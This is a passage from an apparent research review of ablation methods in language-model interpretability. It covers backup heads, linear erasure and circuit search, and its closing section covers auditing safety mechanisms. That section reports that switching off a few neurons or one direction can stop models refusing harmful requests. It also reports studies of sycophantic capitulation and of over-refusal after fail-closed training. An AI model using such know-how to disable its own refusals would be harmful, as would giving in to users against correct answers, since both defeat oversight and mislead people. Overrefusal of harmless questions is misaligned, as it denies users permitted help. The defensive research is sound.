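The community in GPT-2 small combines redundancy with dependence. One of its heads records which token came just before each position, and five induction heads use that record to find the right place to copy from. Removing the first head lowers the score by 1.9 per cent, and removing the 24 others outside the induction five lowers it by 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 lowers it by 72.9 per cent, nearly five times the sum, so the first head and the 24 others compensate for each other's loss. But they cannot replace the five induction heads, since removing only those five lowers the score by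 60.8 per cent.

The community results are much weaker for the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to include 222 of the community's own heads. That control destroyed 90.5 per cent of the copying. Removing 443 heads from outside the community, without matching layers, destroyed only 2.9 per cent, so the number of heads doesn't explain the lost copying, but the layers they come from might. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage.

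Wang chose the two directions by first adding up each direction's squared couplings with all the heads and with the model's input and output matrices. Copying depends on position, so from the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang picked the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about which token is present. Deleting these two directions at the input of every layer and before the output destroyed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying in six models, the five in the table and Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 directions.

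The contrast between heads and directions is clearest in GPT-2 large. The model lost less than 4 per cent of its copying without its five main induction heads, but deleting its two directions raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.26 to 10.25 nats. The loss on the first block hardly changed. Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 nats. We would expect some of that increase because copying also helps predict ordinary text.

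In the Pythia models, deleting the directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, about as much as zeroing two super weights did in OLMo-7B. A model damaged that badly can do very little, so the result is weak evidence for a channel specific to copying. Wang also set the directions to zero rather than to their average values. In Pythia-6.9B, these directions overlap strongly with the two entries of the residual stream that have the largest activations, so deleting them may have changed the scale of everything else in the stream. The overlap is small in the GPT-2 models.

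Deleting two random directions had almost no effect in these six models, but this is a weak control. Deleting *k* random directions out of *d* leaves any particular direction with 1 − *k*/*d* of its strength on average, or 99.7 per cent for two out of 768. Wang's comparison with the two main directions of the position embeddings is more informative. Deleting those reduced copying by only about 2 per cent in GPT-2 medium and large. In a seventh model, GPT-Neo, deleting random pairs of directions reduced copying by 60 to 98 per cent, so Wang excluded it from this test.

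Wang also removed the neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6 per cent, and removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5 per cent. In this one model, copying depends only slightly on any small set of neurons, heavily on five heads, and almost entirely on two directions.

### When deleting a direction looks harmless

Researchers often train a linear probe to read a feature from a layer, delete the direction the probe uses, and check whether the model still performs its task. If it does, they conclude that the model doesn't need the feature. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the deletion removes the feature.

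Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers, on three tasks. The networks had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, the cumulative effect of shuffling three items, or how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang deleted the direction a probe used to read the tracked feature, then trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In one transformer on the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly. Because the feature was still readable in these cases, the drop in the model's accuracy, whether large or small, did not test whether the model could do without the feature.

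Jiang then used repeated projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. On the odd-or-even and shuffling tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9 per cent of the accuracy above chance, which made the representations look unimportant. Repeated projection removed 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, so most of the accuracy above chance in those nine depended on these representations. Deleting equally many random directions removed no more than 3.9 per cent.

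The reversal is convincing, but it doesn't show how many directions the model relies on. Repeated projection deleted an average of 66 to 100 of each layer's 128 directions, and many runs reached the limit of 100 before the probes fell to chance. Even after 100 random deletions, any given direction keeps about 22 per cent of its strength on average, which may be enough for an odd-or-even decision that depends only on a sign. The random control shows that the damage depends on which directions are deleted, but it is a weak test of a signal carried by one direction.

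Pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, gave similar results. Repeated projection reduced their accuracy by 89 and 71 per cent, while removing random directions reduced it by 1 and 2 per cent. Results varied widely between training runs. In one run of a small network, repeated projection brought the probe down to chance after 23 deletions, but the model lost no accuracy.

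### When one direction is enough

For a feature with two values, deleting one well-chosen direction removes everything a linear probe could read. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector. Because the usual loss functions are convex, the average loss for the class is at least the loss at that average score. If all classes share one average vector, they all get the same average score, so the probe cannot beat a constant guess.

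Deleting the single direction between two class averages is enough to make them equal. Jiang's example of a surviving copy shows how this differs from deleting the direction a probe uses. Suppose a feature *y* is either 1 or −1 and a layer stores it twice, as (*y*, *y*). A probe may use only the first entry, and deleting that entry leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can recover *y* perfectly. But the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so deleting the direction between them leaves (0, 0) and removes both copies. The same method would remove all ten copies written by a single head in the earlier example.

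Linearly erasing a feature with *K* values requires removing at most *K* − 1 directions. *LEACE* removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 word classes, such as noun and verb, from a layer of the language model BERT. Repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed linearly readable gender information from word vectors with one direction between class averages, where repeated projection needs 10 to 15. The number of rounds in repeated projection depends on how the method picks its directions, so it is a poor measure of redundancy.

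Deleting hundreds of directions also damages unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed information about grammatical relations from BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94.1 per cent accuracy.

| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removing the feature | Accuracy after as many random projections |
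|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Directions from class averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| *LEACE* | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Random projections harmed BERT even more than repeated projection did, so the damage from repeated projection does not show that BERT depends almost wholly on grammatical relations. The two targeted methods show a smaller dependence that the random control cannot explain. Jiang's odd-or-even networks could be checked in the same way, by deleting the single direction between the class averages and testing whether the networks still work.

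Real models do store copies of the same information. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split BERT's 768 activation values into two halves and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. One half gave 2.2 nats, the other 2.6, and both together only 2.7, so most of the information is in both halves. A probe may therefore read one copy while the model uses the other. Tucker and colleagues then trained probes with dropout, which pushes them to use every copy, and found that a question-answering model used grammatical structure where ordinary probes had suggested it did not.

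### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Equal class averages block only linear probes. If a value is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 with equal probability for the other, both averages are 0, but squaring the value reveals the class. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted the one direction, a nonlinear classifier still identified gender with 81.6 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 85.0 per cent after repeated projection, so deleting more directions did not hide gender any better. The later layers of a neural network are also nonlinear and may recover information that a linear probe cannot.

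Information can also stay linearly readable within subgroups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays, but it remained detectable among patients who had the same diagnosis. Suppose a measurement is 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for the others, with 2 subtracted for anyone with a collapsed lung. If 75 per cent of patients with a tube and 25 per cent of the others have a collapsed lung, the average is −0.5 in both groups. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score 1 higher, so anyone who knows the diagnosis from another source can tell who has a tube.

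Erasing a feature at one layer may therefore not remove it from later ones. *LEACE* describes a procedure that erases it at the input of every layer in turn. Erasing word classes this way in LLaMA-7B raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser raised it to 3.24, so the damage depends on the eraser as well as the feature.

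### Naming the unit

Researchers who claim that a function is redundant should say what they removed (neurons, heads or directions) and from which layers. In GPT-2 large, for example, copying is redundant when the five main induction heads are removed, but not when two directions are deleted throughout the network. Researchers who remove directions should also say how they chose them, because deleting a probe's direction can give the opposite answer from deleting the direction between class averages.

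Jiang uses a transformer for nested brackets to argue that "redundancy across components does not imply redundancy across directions." The four heads in its first layer attend to the brackets in almost identical ways, so Jiang infers that none is necessary, but did not test this by removing them. Deleting 32 of that layer's 128 directions, chosen by repeated projection, removed 83 per cent of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4 per cent.

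## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

The four explanations of a cliff predict different results when a researcher changes the removal order, the score or the replacement value, looks at single runs, or tests a larger network. In the table, N marks predictions that match published results from trained neural networks, G marks those that match published results from percolation theory or simulated networks, and I marks those inferred from the explanation itself.

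| Explanation | Random removal | Fixed targeted removal | Recalculated removal | Single runs and averages | New score or replacement value | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted redundancy | Late cliff (N) | Somewhat earlier cliff (N) | Earlier again, because re-ranking exposes backups (I) | Runs collapse at about the same point, so the average keeps the cliff (I) | Cliff stays (I) | Similar position, sharper cliff (G) |
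| A few critical parts | Little or gradual damage while the critical parts survive (N) | Collapse almost at once if the ranking finds them (N) | Much the same, unless the critical parts are mutual backups (I) | Runs collapse at scattered points, so the average slopes (I) | Collapse appears in every score (N) but may shrink with average values (I) | Number of critical parts stays small (N) |
| Interdependence | Accelerating decline, then a jump (G) | Earlier jump (I) | Much the same as fixed removal (I) | Runs jump, but the average slopes in small networks (G) | Jump stays (I) | Jump keeps its size, and runs agree more closely (G) |
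| Measurement | Often a gradual decline (G) | Possible cliff where the ranking empties a layer (N) | Cliff moves or disappears (I) | If the score is the cause, every run declines smoothly on a continuous score (I) | Cliff moves or disappears (I) | No clear prediction (I) |

Experiments on trained networks mainly support the predictions about random and fixed removal. The interdependence row is the least certain because none of its predictions comes from a trained network.

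The easiest test is to plot the individual runs, since a researcher who has averaged them already has the data. The rows describe pure cases, but a network can fit two of them, as the small Llama model with four interchangeable critical neurons does.

### Damaging a healthy run and repairing a damaged one

An ablation curve only ever removes parts. Researchers can also restore them, and the two directions reveal different wiring.

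Both methods use a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as usual, and a corrupted prompt that changes the answer. In the Mary and John example, the corrupted prompt might say that Alice, rather than John, gives someone a drink. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one part's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and copies in one part's activation from the clean prompt. Noising shows whether the usual answer depends on that part when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and denoising shows whether that part can restore the answer when the rest runs on the corrupted prompt.

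Chen and colleagues sorted connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and additive groups. They illustrated the difference with a tiny transformer in which two heads, A and B, feed one output. The truth table gives the output for each combination of working (1) and removed (0) heads. In the additive version, A adds 1 to the output and B adds 1.5.

| A | B | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
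| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row, and denoising starts from the bottom row. The next table shows what each does to head A and adds a fourth wiring, in which the output needs any two of three heads.

| Wiring | Noising removes A | Denoising restores A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
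| Additive | 2.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 |
| Any two of three | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Noising misses OR groups because B still works and compensates for A. Denoising misses AND groups because B is still broken, so restoring A has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda had described the same asymmetry in 2024. Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. They class a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. This needs about twice as many runs as noising alone.

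The combination also explains why a published circuit can look complete while leaving out backups. To reproduce the model's output, a circuit needs every AND and additive connection but only one from each OR group. A search that removes connections one by one, and leaves each one out if the output doesn't change, will therefore discard all but one connection in each OR group, and the order of the search determines which one it keeps.

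The sorting depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off for a meaningful effect. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some additive connections will appear only on the noising list and be mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making the lists equally long, but equal length is only a convention, so the resulting shares of AND and OR connections are weak evidence of how common each is. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a search finds can depend strongly on the score and the cut-off.

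The "any two of three" row shows a more basic gap, because both methods miss all three heads. Removing one head does nothing because two remain, and restoring one does nothing because two are needed. Both methods also miss all four parts when two chains of two parts each back each other up. Chen and colleagues' guarantee of full recovery assumes that each group feeds the output directly, and it covers only their three types of group. It does not cover neurons that need a minimum number of active inputs, as in the cultures of living neurons.

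### The same part in two backgrounds

How much a component matters depends on the state of the others, and noising and denoising are the two extremes. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, calculated how much control each input has over a logic gate when every input is on with probability *p*. In an OR gate, switching one input changes the output by 1 − *p* on average, because it matters only if the other input is off. Jansma counts that share of control as redundant and the remaining *p* as synergistic. In an AND gate, the shares are reversed. Whether a gate's inputs look redundant therefore depends on *p* as well as on the type of gate. Noising an OR gate corresponds to *p* = 1, where switching one input has no effect, and denoising corresponds to *p* = 0, where it has full effect.

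The gap can be large in a real model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name prompts. Denoising head 9.9, one of the three name movers, raised the correct name's margin by 2.575, more than denoising any other head. Noising the same head lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th.

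Heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse. Noising ranked all nine heads in three such groups among the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of the nine that high. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so the heads that would use the restored signal lacked the other inputs they needed.

The prompts affect how far the two rankings disagree. On the name task in GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the gap must be small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers respond almost linearly. So when the prompts are nearly identical, agreement between noising and denoising is weak evidence against backups.

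### Measuring how two parts interact

To find out whether two parts cover for each other, a researcher can remove each one alone and then both together. Their interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages:

interaction(A, B) = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

In the truth table, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for OR, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND and 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0 for the additive version. The interaction also equals the change in the damage from removing one part when the other is already gone, which is the idea behind conditional co-ablation.

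Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is a clear backup. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising it lowers the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers are removed, so its interaction with them is +0.26. To test parts in series, they paired the heads that detect a repeated name with the heads that use this signal to steer the model away from that name. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, meaning that removing one head does less harm once the other is gone.

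Two heads can have a positive interaction without either being a backup for the other. Head 10.7 normally pushes GPT-2 small towards the wrong name, so removing it raises the margin by 1.25. If head 8.6 has already been removed, removing head 10.7 raises the margin by only 0.62. The interaction is +0.63, larger than that of the real backup, but neither head compensates for the loss of the other. Researchers therefore need to report the separate effects as well as the interaction.

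Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which earlier researchers had labelled as backups, had interactions of at most 0.02 in magnitude with the name movers. These heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, so they look more like additional name movers than backups that stay inactive until the name movers fail.

If either of two parts could do the whole job, removing one would do no damage but removing both would, so the interaction would be positive. Some papers instead interpret a negative interaction as redundancy, on the grounds that the parts' effects overlap. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) does this for medical language models, and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does it for a classifier of particle collisions.

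Removing two heads together from the particle classifier's first layer lowered the score by 0.732, while the losses from removing each one alone added up to 2.244. At least one of the separate losses must therefore have been 1.122 or more, so removing that head alone did more harm than removing both. Neither backups nor a simple chain would produce this result. The two heads may partly cancel each other's effects, so that removing only one leaves the other's effect at full strength.

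The choice of damage score also affects how much parts seem to interact. Many studies use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output. If two independent removals shift the output equally far in the same direction, removing both gives about four times the divergence of removing one, rather than twice, so the parts seem to interact even though their effects on the output add. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports that removing ten heads together produced 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of their separate divergences for two kinds of sycophancy. Backups could explain that excess, but so could the way the divergence grows with the change in output.

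Some researchers compare models by dividing the interaction by the sum of the separate damages. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* warns that this ratio is unstable when the sum is near zero, as it is for dormant backups.

### Pairs are not enough

Four mutual backups show no interaction in pairs or triples, because any one of them keeps the function going. Only the joint removal of all four reveals them. For larger sets, Gong and colleagues define an interaction by adding and subtracting the damage from every subset. For three parts it is

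damage(ABC) − damage(AB) − damage(AC) − damage(BC) + damage(A) + damage(B) + damage(C)

The damage from removing any set of parts then equals the sum of all the interactions within it, including the effect of removing each part alone. Measuring them all soon takes a lot of compute, since 100 candidate parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

| Size of set | Number of sets | Time at one second per test |
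|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 83 minutes |
| 3 | 161,700 | 45 hours |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 45 days |

Removing many parts at once and working out their separate effects afterwards can reduce the number of tests needed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats each test as an equation where the observed damage equals the sum of the removed parts' unknown effects plus an error. In a small transformer with 32 candidate locations, 12 such tests recovered the separate effects with a correlation of 0.989. This worked because four of the locations had nearly all the influence.

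Erramilli recommends adding pair interactions only if the simple sum fails to predict new combinations. In an experiment on refusals in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the sum, after calibration, explained 98.3 per cent of the variance in combinations left out of the fit. Adding pairs brought no detectable improvement there, but it did help in the name circuit of GPT-2 small.

A good fit can still miss a large set of backups. If each test removes a random tenth of the parts, a given four are all removed in only one test in 10,000, so even a catastrophic interaction among them would barely affect the fit. Removing a random half raises that to one test in 16, but such heavy damage may break the model for other reasons.

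Removing more heads also doesn't always do more harm. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the published name circuit, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing. If the circuit's heads were removed first and the rest afterwards, the ablation curve would therefore fall and then partly recover.

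This undermines searches that remove one part at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which three parts feed an exclusive-or. The first carries the right answer, and the other two carry identical signals that cancel. Removing either of those two spoils the output, so a one-at-a-time test keeps all three parts, even though removing both would leave the answer intact. The paper also proves that a greedy search finds a circuit with no removable subset if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The results from GPT-2 small suggest that ordinary ablation scores do not guarantee this condition.

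### Proving that no backup exists

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that there are limits to how much a better search algorithm could help with the problem of numbers. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the feed-forward blocks of transformers. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

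They showed that finding a minimal circuit within a given size limit, one that reproduces the network's output on a single input, is NP-complete. No efficient algorithm can solve every case of such a problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It is not yet known whether the problem becomes easier without the size limit. They also showed that finding a set of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-complete, and they ruled out five standard kinds of efficient approximation for finding the smallest such set. An efficient algorithm can find a weaker kind of circuit, in which at least one neuron is known to be essential but others may be superfluous.

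Their result on robustness is the most relevant to backups. The problem is to decide, for a list of candidate neurons and one input, whether the output would survive no matter which *k* or fewer of them were removed. A single harmful set is enough to prove that it would not, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method solves it in every case unless P = NP.

If removing a part ends the behaviour, that single ablation is enough to show that no backup took over on the inputs tested. If removing the part changes nothing, calling it irrelevant requires showing that no minimal cut contains it. Adolfi and colleagues do not analyse that exact claim, but it likewise requires showing that no harmful combination exists.

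These are worst-case results, and trained networks could be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues note that redundancy might even help, because a working circuit is easier to find when a network has many. The circuits found would then be competing explanations of the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence so far discouraging for the hope that real networks are easy to search.

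Adolfi and colleagues prove that the difficulty of the robustness problem can be confined to the number of candidates, so the problem is manageable even in a large network if the list of candidates is short. Twenty candidates have 1,048,576 subsets, which a researcher can test exhaustively. Testing every set of up to three among 40 candidates takes 10,700 ablations. A researcher can therefore establish whether ablating up to three of 40 named heads changes the answer on a fixed set of prompts with a stated replacement value, but cannot feasibly do the same for the whole model.

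Proofs that cover a continuous range of inputs take even more computation. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to certify circuits in small image classifiers. Finding a certified circuit for handwritten digits took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for a search that tested only sample images. They also looked for sets of parts whose removal would break every circuit, but only up to sets of three.

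### A minimum report for an ablation curve

No single experiment covers all these possibilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining restoration with ablation, new families of prompts and control interventions on unrelated activations. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tested five cases, and in all of them restoring a circuit had a clearly different effect from removing it, so neither test can replace the other.

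For the curve itself, a report should contain at least the following:

- Several removal orders, including a random one, a fixed ranking and a ranking recalculated after each removal. If the cliff stays put under all three, the ranking did not create it.
- The single runs behind every average, with the number of runs, so that readers can see whether they collapse together or at scattered points.
- Random controls matched to the targeted parts in number and layer, and where possible in damage, like the sets of wrong heads that Gong and colleagues used.
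- Two replacement values, such as zero and the average. Even two may be too few. When Hadad and colleagues let the removed parts take any value they could have on slightly altered images, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages still matched the full network.
- A continuous score, such as the margin or the loss, next to any accuracy figure. In one image-and-text model, *Qwen-VL 7B*, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that 85.5 per cent of the answers that changed when a group of 21 heads was missing did not change when any single head was. That looks like redundancy, but across the models tested, removing single heads still shifted the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Many small contributions that add up would give the same result.

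## What ablation can tell an auditor of safety mechanisms

Suppose an auditor believes that a certain group of neurons makes a language model refuse harmful requests, and wants to know how much damage the model could take and still refuse them. The auditor can switch the group off and count refusals, but may misread the result in three ways. If the model refuses as often as before, the auditor may conclude that the neurons are irrelevant when backup components have taken over their function. If refusals collapse, the auditor may mistake the neurons for the whole mechanism when they are only one necessary part. If general ability falls along with refusals, the auditor may conclude that the neurons have a role in safety when the ablation has damaged the model as a whole. Tests of honesty and other safety-relevant behaviour carry the same risks.

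### Neurons that the first search missed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for safety neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They searched in three rounds, using harmful text requests, and switched off the neurons already found before each new round. The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns give the fall in refusals, in percentage points, after the full list of neurons was ablated.

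| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Requests like those in the search | Requests from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 29.5 | 8.0 |

In each of the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 per cent of the neurons on the final list. The final lists are probably incomplete too, because the third round still found 30 neurons in Gemma-4-31B, one more than the second.

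Li and colleagues regard the neurons found in later rounds as backups that self-repair had hidden. The counts alone don't establish this, because each round tested a limited number of candidates and the first may have missed some neurons that were active all along. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, an auditor can tell by measuring whether a neuron's effect grows after the others are ablated.

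The team also paired every picture with the same neutral request, so that only a harmful picture could trigger a refusal, and looked for neurons behind those refusals. They found none in Gemma-4-31B, although it refused more than 90 per cent of the time. They found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking either, but that model refused only 5.7 per cent of the time, so there were few refusals to explain. Gemma's refusals may depend on too many neurons for a test of one neuron at a time to detect, or on the image-processing part of the model, which the team did not search.

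### A collapse on one set of prompts

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search with pictures found a single neuron. Switching it off lowered refusals by 40 points on pictures from the collections used in the search, but did not change refusals on pictures from elsewhere. An auditor who saw only the first result would think that all visual refusal in this model depends on one neuron. Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons found with pictures respond to surface features that recur in the search images.

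The neurons found with text transferred better, but the drop in refusals still depended on the prompts. Ablating 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B lowered refusals by 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find them, by 21 on a second collection and by 87 on a third. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablating 92 neurons lowered refusals on the third collection only from 98 to 87 per cent, so most refusals there did not depend on those neurons.

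The loss can also depend on what counts as a refusal. Li and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the probability that a reply opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Ablating such a neuron could remove the phrase while the model still refuses in other words. They therefore compared the fall in stock phrases with the fall in refusals as judged by another language model. Across models, the judged fall ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 times the fall in stock phrases. At 0.09, a 50-point drop in stock phrases would mean only 4.5 points fewer refusals. In the models with the lowest ratios, ablation had mainly changed the wording.

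### When the ablation breaks the model

Li and colleagues also deleted directions linked to text refusal from one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Deleting 100 directions lowered refusals by 7 points, and deleting 500 lowered them by 27. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to general damage, because perplexity on harmless text rose nearly twelvefold after 500 deletions, and deleting 500 random directions also lowered refusals by 12 points. Without those two checks, the drop could look like a late cliff in a redundant safety mechanism.

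A model broken by ablation can look safe or unsafe, depending on the test. If it produces only gibberish, it neither refuses nor gives harmful answers, so it fails a test that counts refusals and passes one that counts harmful answers. An auditor therefore needs to measure the ablated model's ordinary abilities, whether its safety score rises or falls.

### A direction linked to giving in to users

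Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, were more careful than most about controls. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions from a pool of 568, then objected to the answers in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. They looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates exchanges where the model switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept the correct one.

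They fixed their hypotheses and a pass mark before collecting any data. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions, then repeated the fit with the outcomes shuffled within each question to measure chance performance. They also tested the method on an easy contrast, whether the user had objected at all, and it separated the two cases perfectly in all eight models. So where the method found no usable direction for giving in, a general fault in the method is unlikely to be the reason.

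The separation score is a ROC-AUC, so random guessing scores 0.5. Three of the eight models reached the pass mark of 0.70. Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from two of these and, as a negative control, from one that had failed. They tested the effect on questions not used in the fit.

| Model | Separation score | Correct answers reversed before removal | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
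|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

They infer that a direction's separation score predicts whether removing it will change behaviour, but one clear effect among three models is weak support. The interval for the negative control, Qwen2.5-1.5B, includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The control is also a different model, so removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would better test whether the effect is specific to this direction.

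Removing the direction left about three-quarters of the reversals in Qwen2.5-7B intact, so Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction plays a part in giving in, not that they have found the mechanism.

They also describe five measurement hazards, several of them large enough to swamp an effect of this size:

- Running the model at lower numerical precision changed the verdict on about one exchange in ten.
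- A model can withdraw a correct answer without committing to a wrong one. Counting these cases as reversals changed which kind of objection seemed to do more harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
- Some objections led models to dispute the premise. Told that its friends disagreed, for example, a model might reply that it has no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99 per cent of apparent withdrawals.
- The software that makes ablation possible caused Llama-3.1-8B to repeat itself in 13 per cent of exchanges, compared with under 1 per cent for ordinary software running the same weights.
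- A significance threshold that worked for a few dozen layers rejected real signals among hundreds of attention heads.

### Redundancy as a design aim

Some researchers now try to build backups into refusal. A safety system is fail-closed if a partial failure leaves it denying access, like a door that locks when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models are fail-open, because disabling one internal direction often stops them refusing. They train a model in ten rounds. In each round they identify a direction that currently drives refusal, switch it off along with all those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. They also train it to keep its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

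After training designed to create backups, the average success rate of attacks fell from 28.4 to 1.6 per cent across five models and six kinds of adversarial prompt. A rival training method without that aim reached 2.1 per cent, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. These results therefore don't show that redundancy caused the gain.

An ablation on Llama3-8B gives more direct evidence. With all ten directions switched off, the trained model answered only 1 per cent of harmful requests, while a comparison model answered 97 per cent. Each round of the comparison model's training had switched off only the latest direction. But the trained model's backups were incomplete. Coalson and Hong searched it afresh and found a single direction whose removal made it answer 17 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 93 per cent in the same test on the original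 model.

The method roughly doubles the computation per training step compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on general tests fell by only half a point, but some models became too cautious. On 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Llama2-7B answered 46 per cent, down from 72, and Gemma2-9B answered 76 per cent, down from 100. The other three models' rates fell by at most 10 points.

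*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to neurons, in a method called distributed safety alignment. Throughout training, the method keeps the 8,000 neurons that most support refusal switched off. It also switches off a changing random 15 per cent of the rest, so that refusal cannot come to depend on another small group. Xie, Shi and colleagues then count how many of 313 harmful requests the model answers after various kinds of damage.

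| Model and damage | Original model | After distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal neurons removed | 279 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal direction removed | 299 | 289 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, refusal neurons removed | 176 | 7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, refusal direction removed | 133 | 17 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal has many interchangeable neurons but still depends on one shared direction. The training removed that dependence almost entirely in LLaMA-3.2-3B but hardly at all in Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor who ablated only neurons would rate the two models as equally robust.

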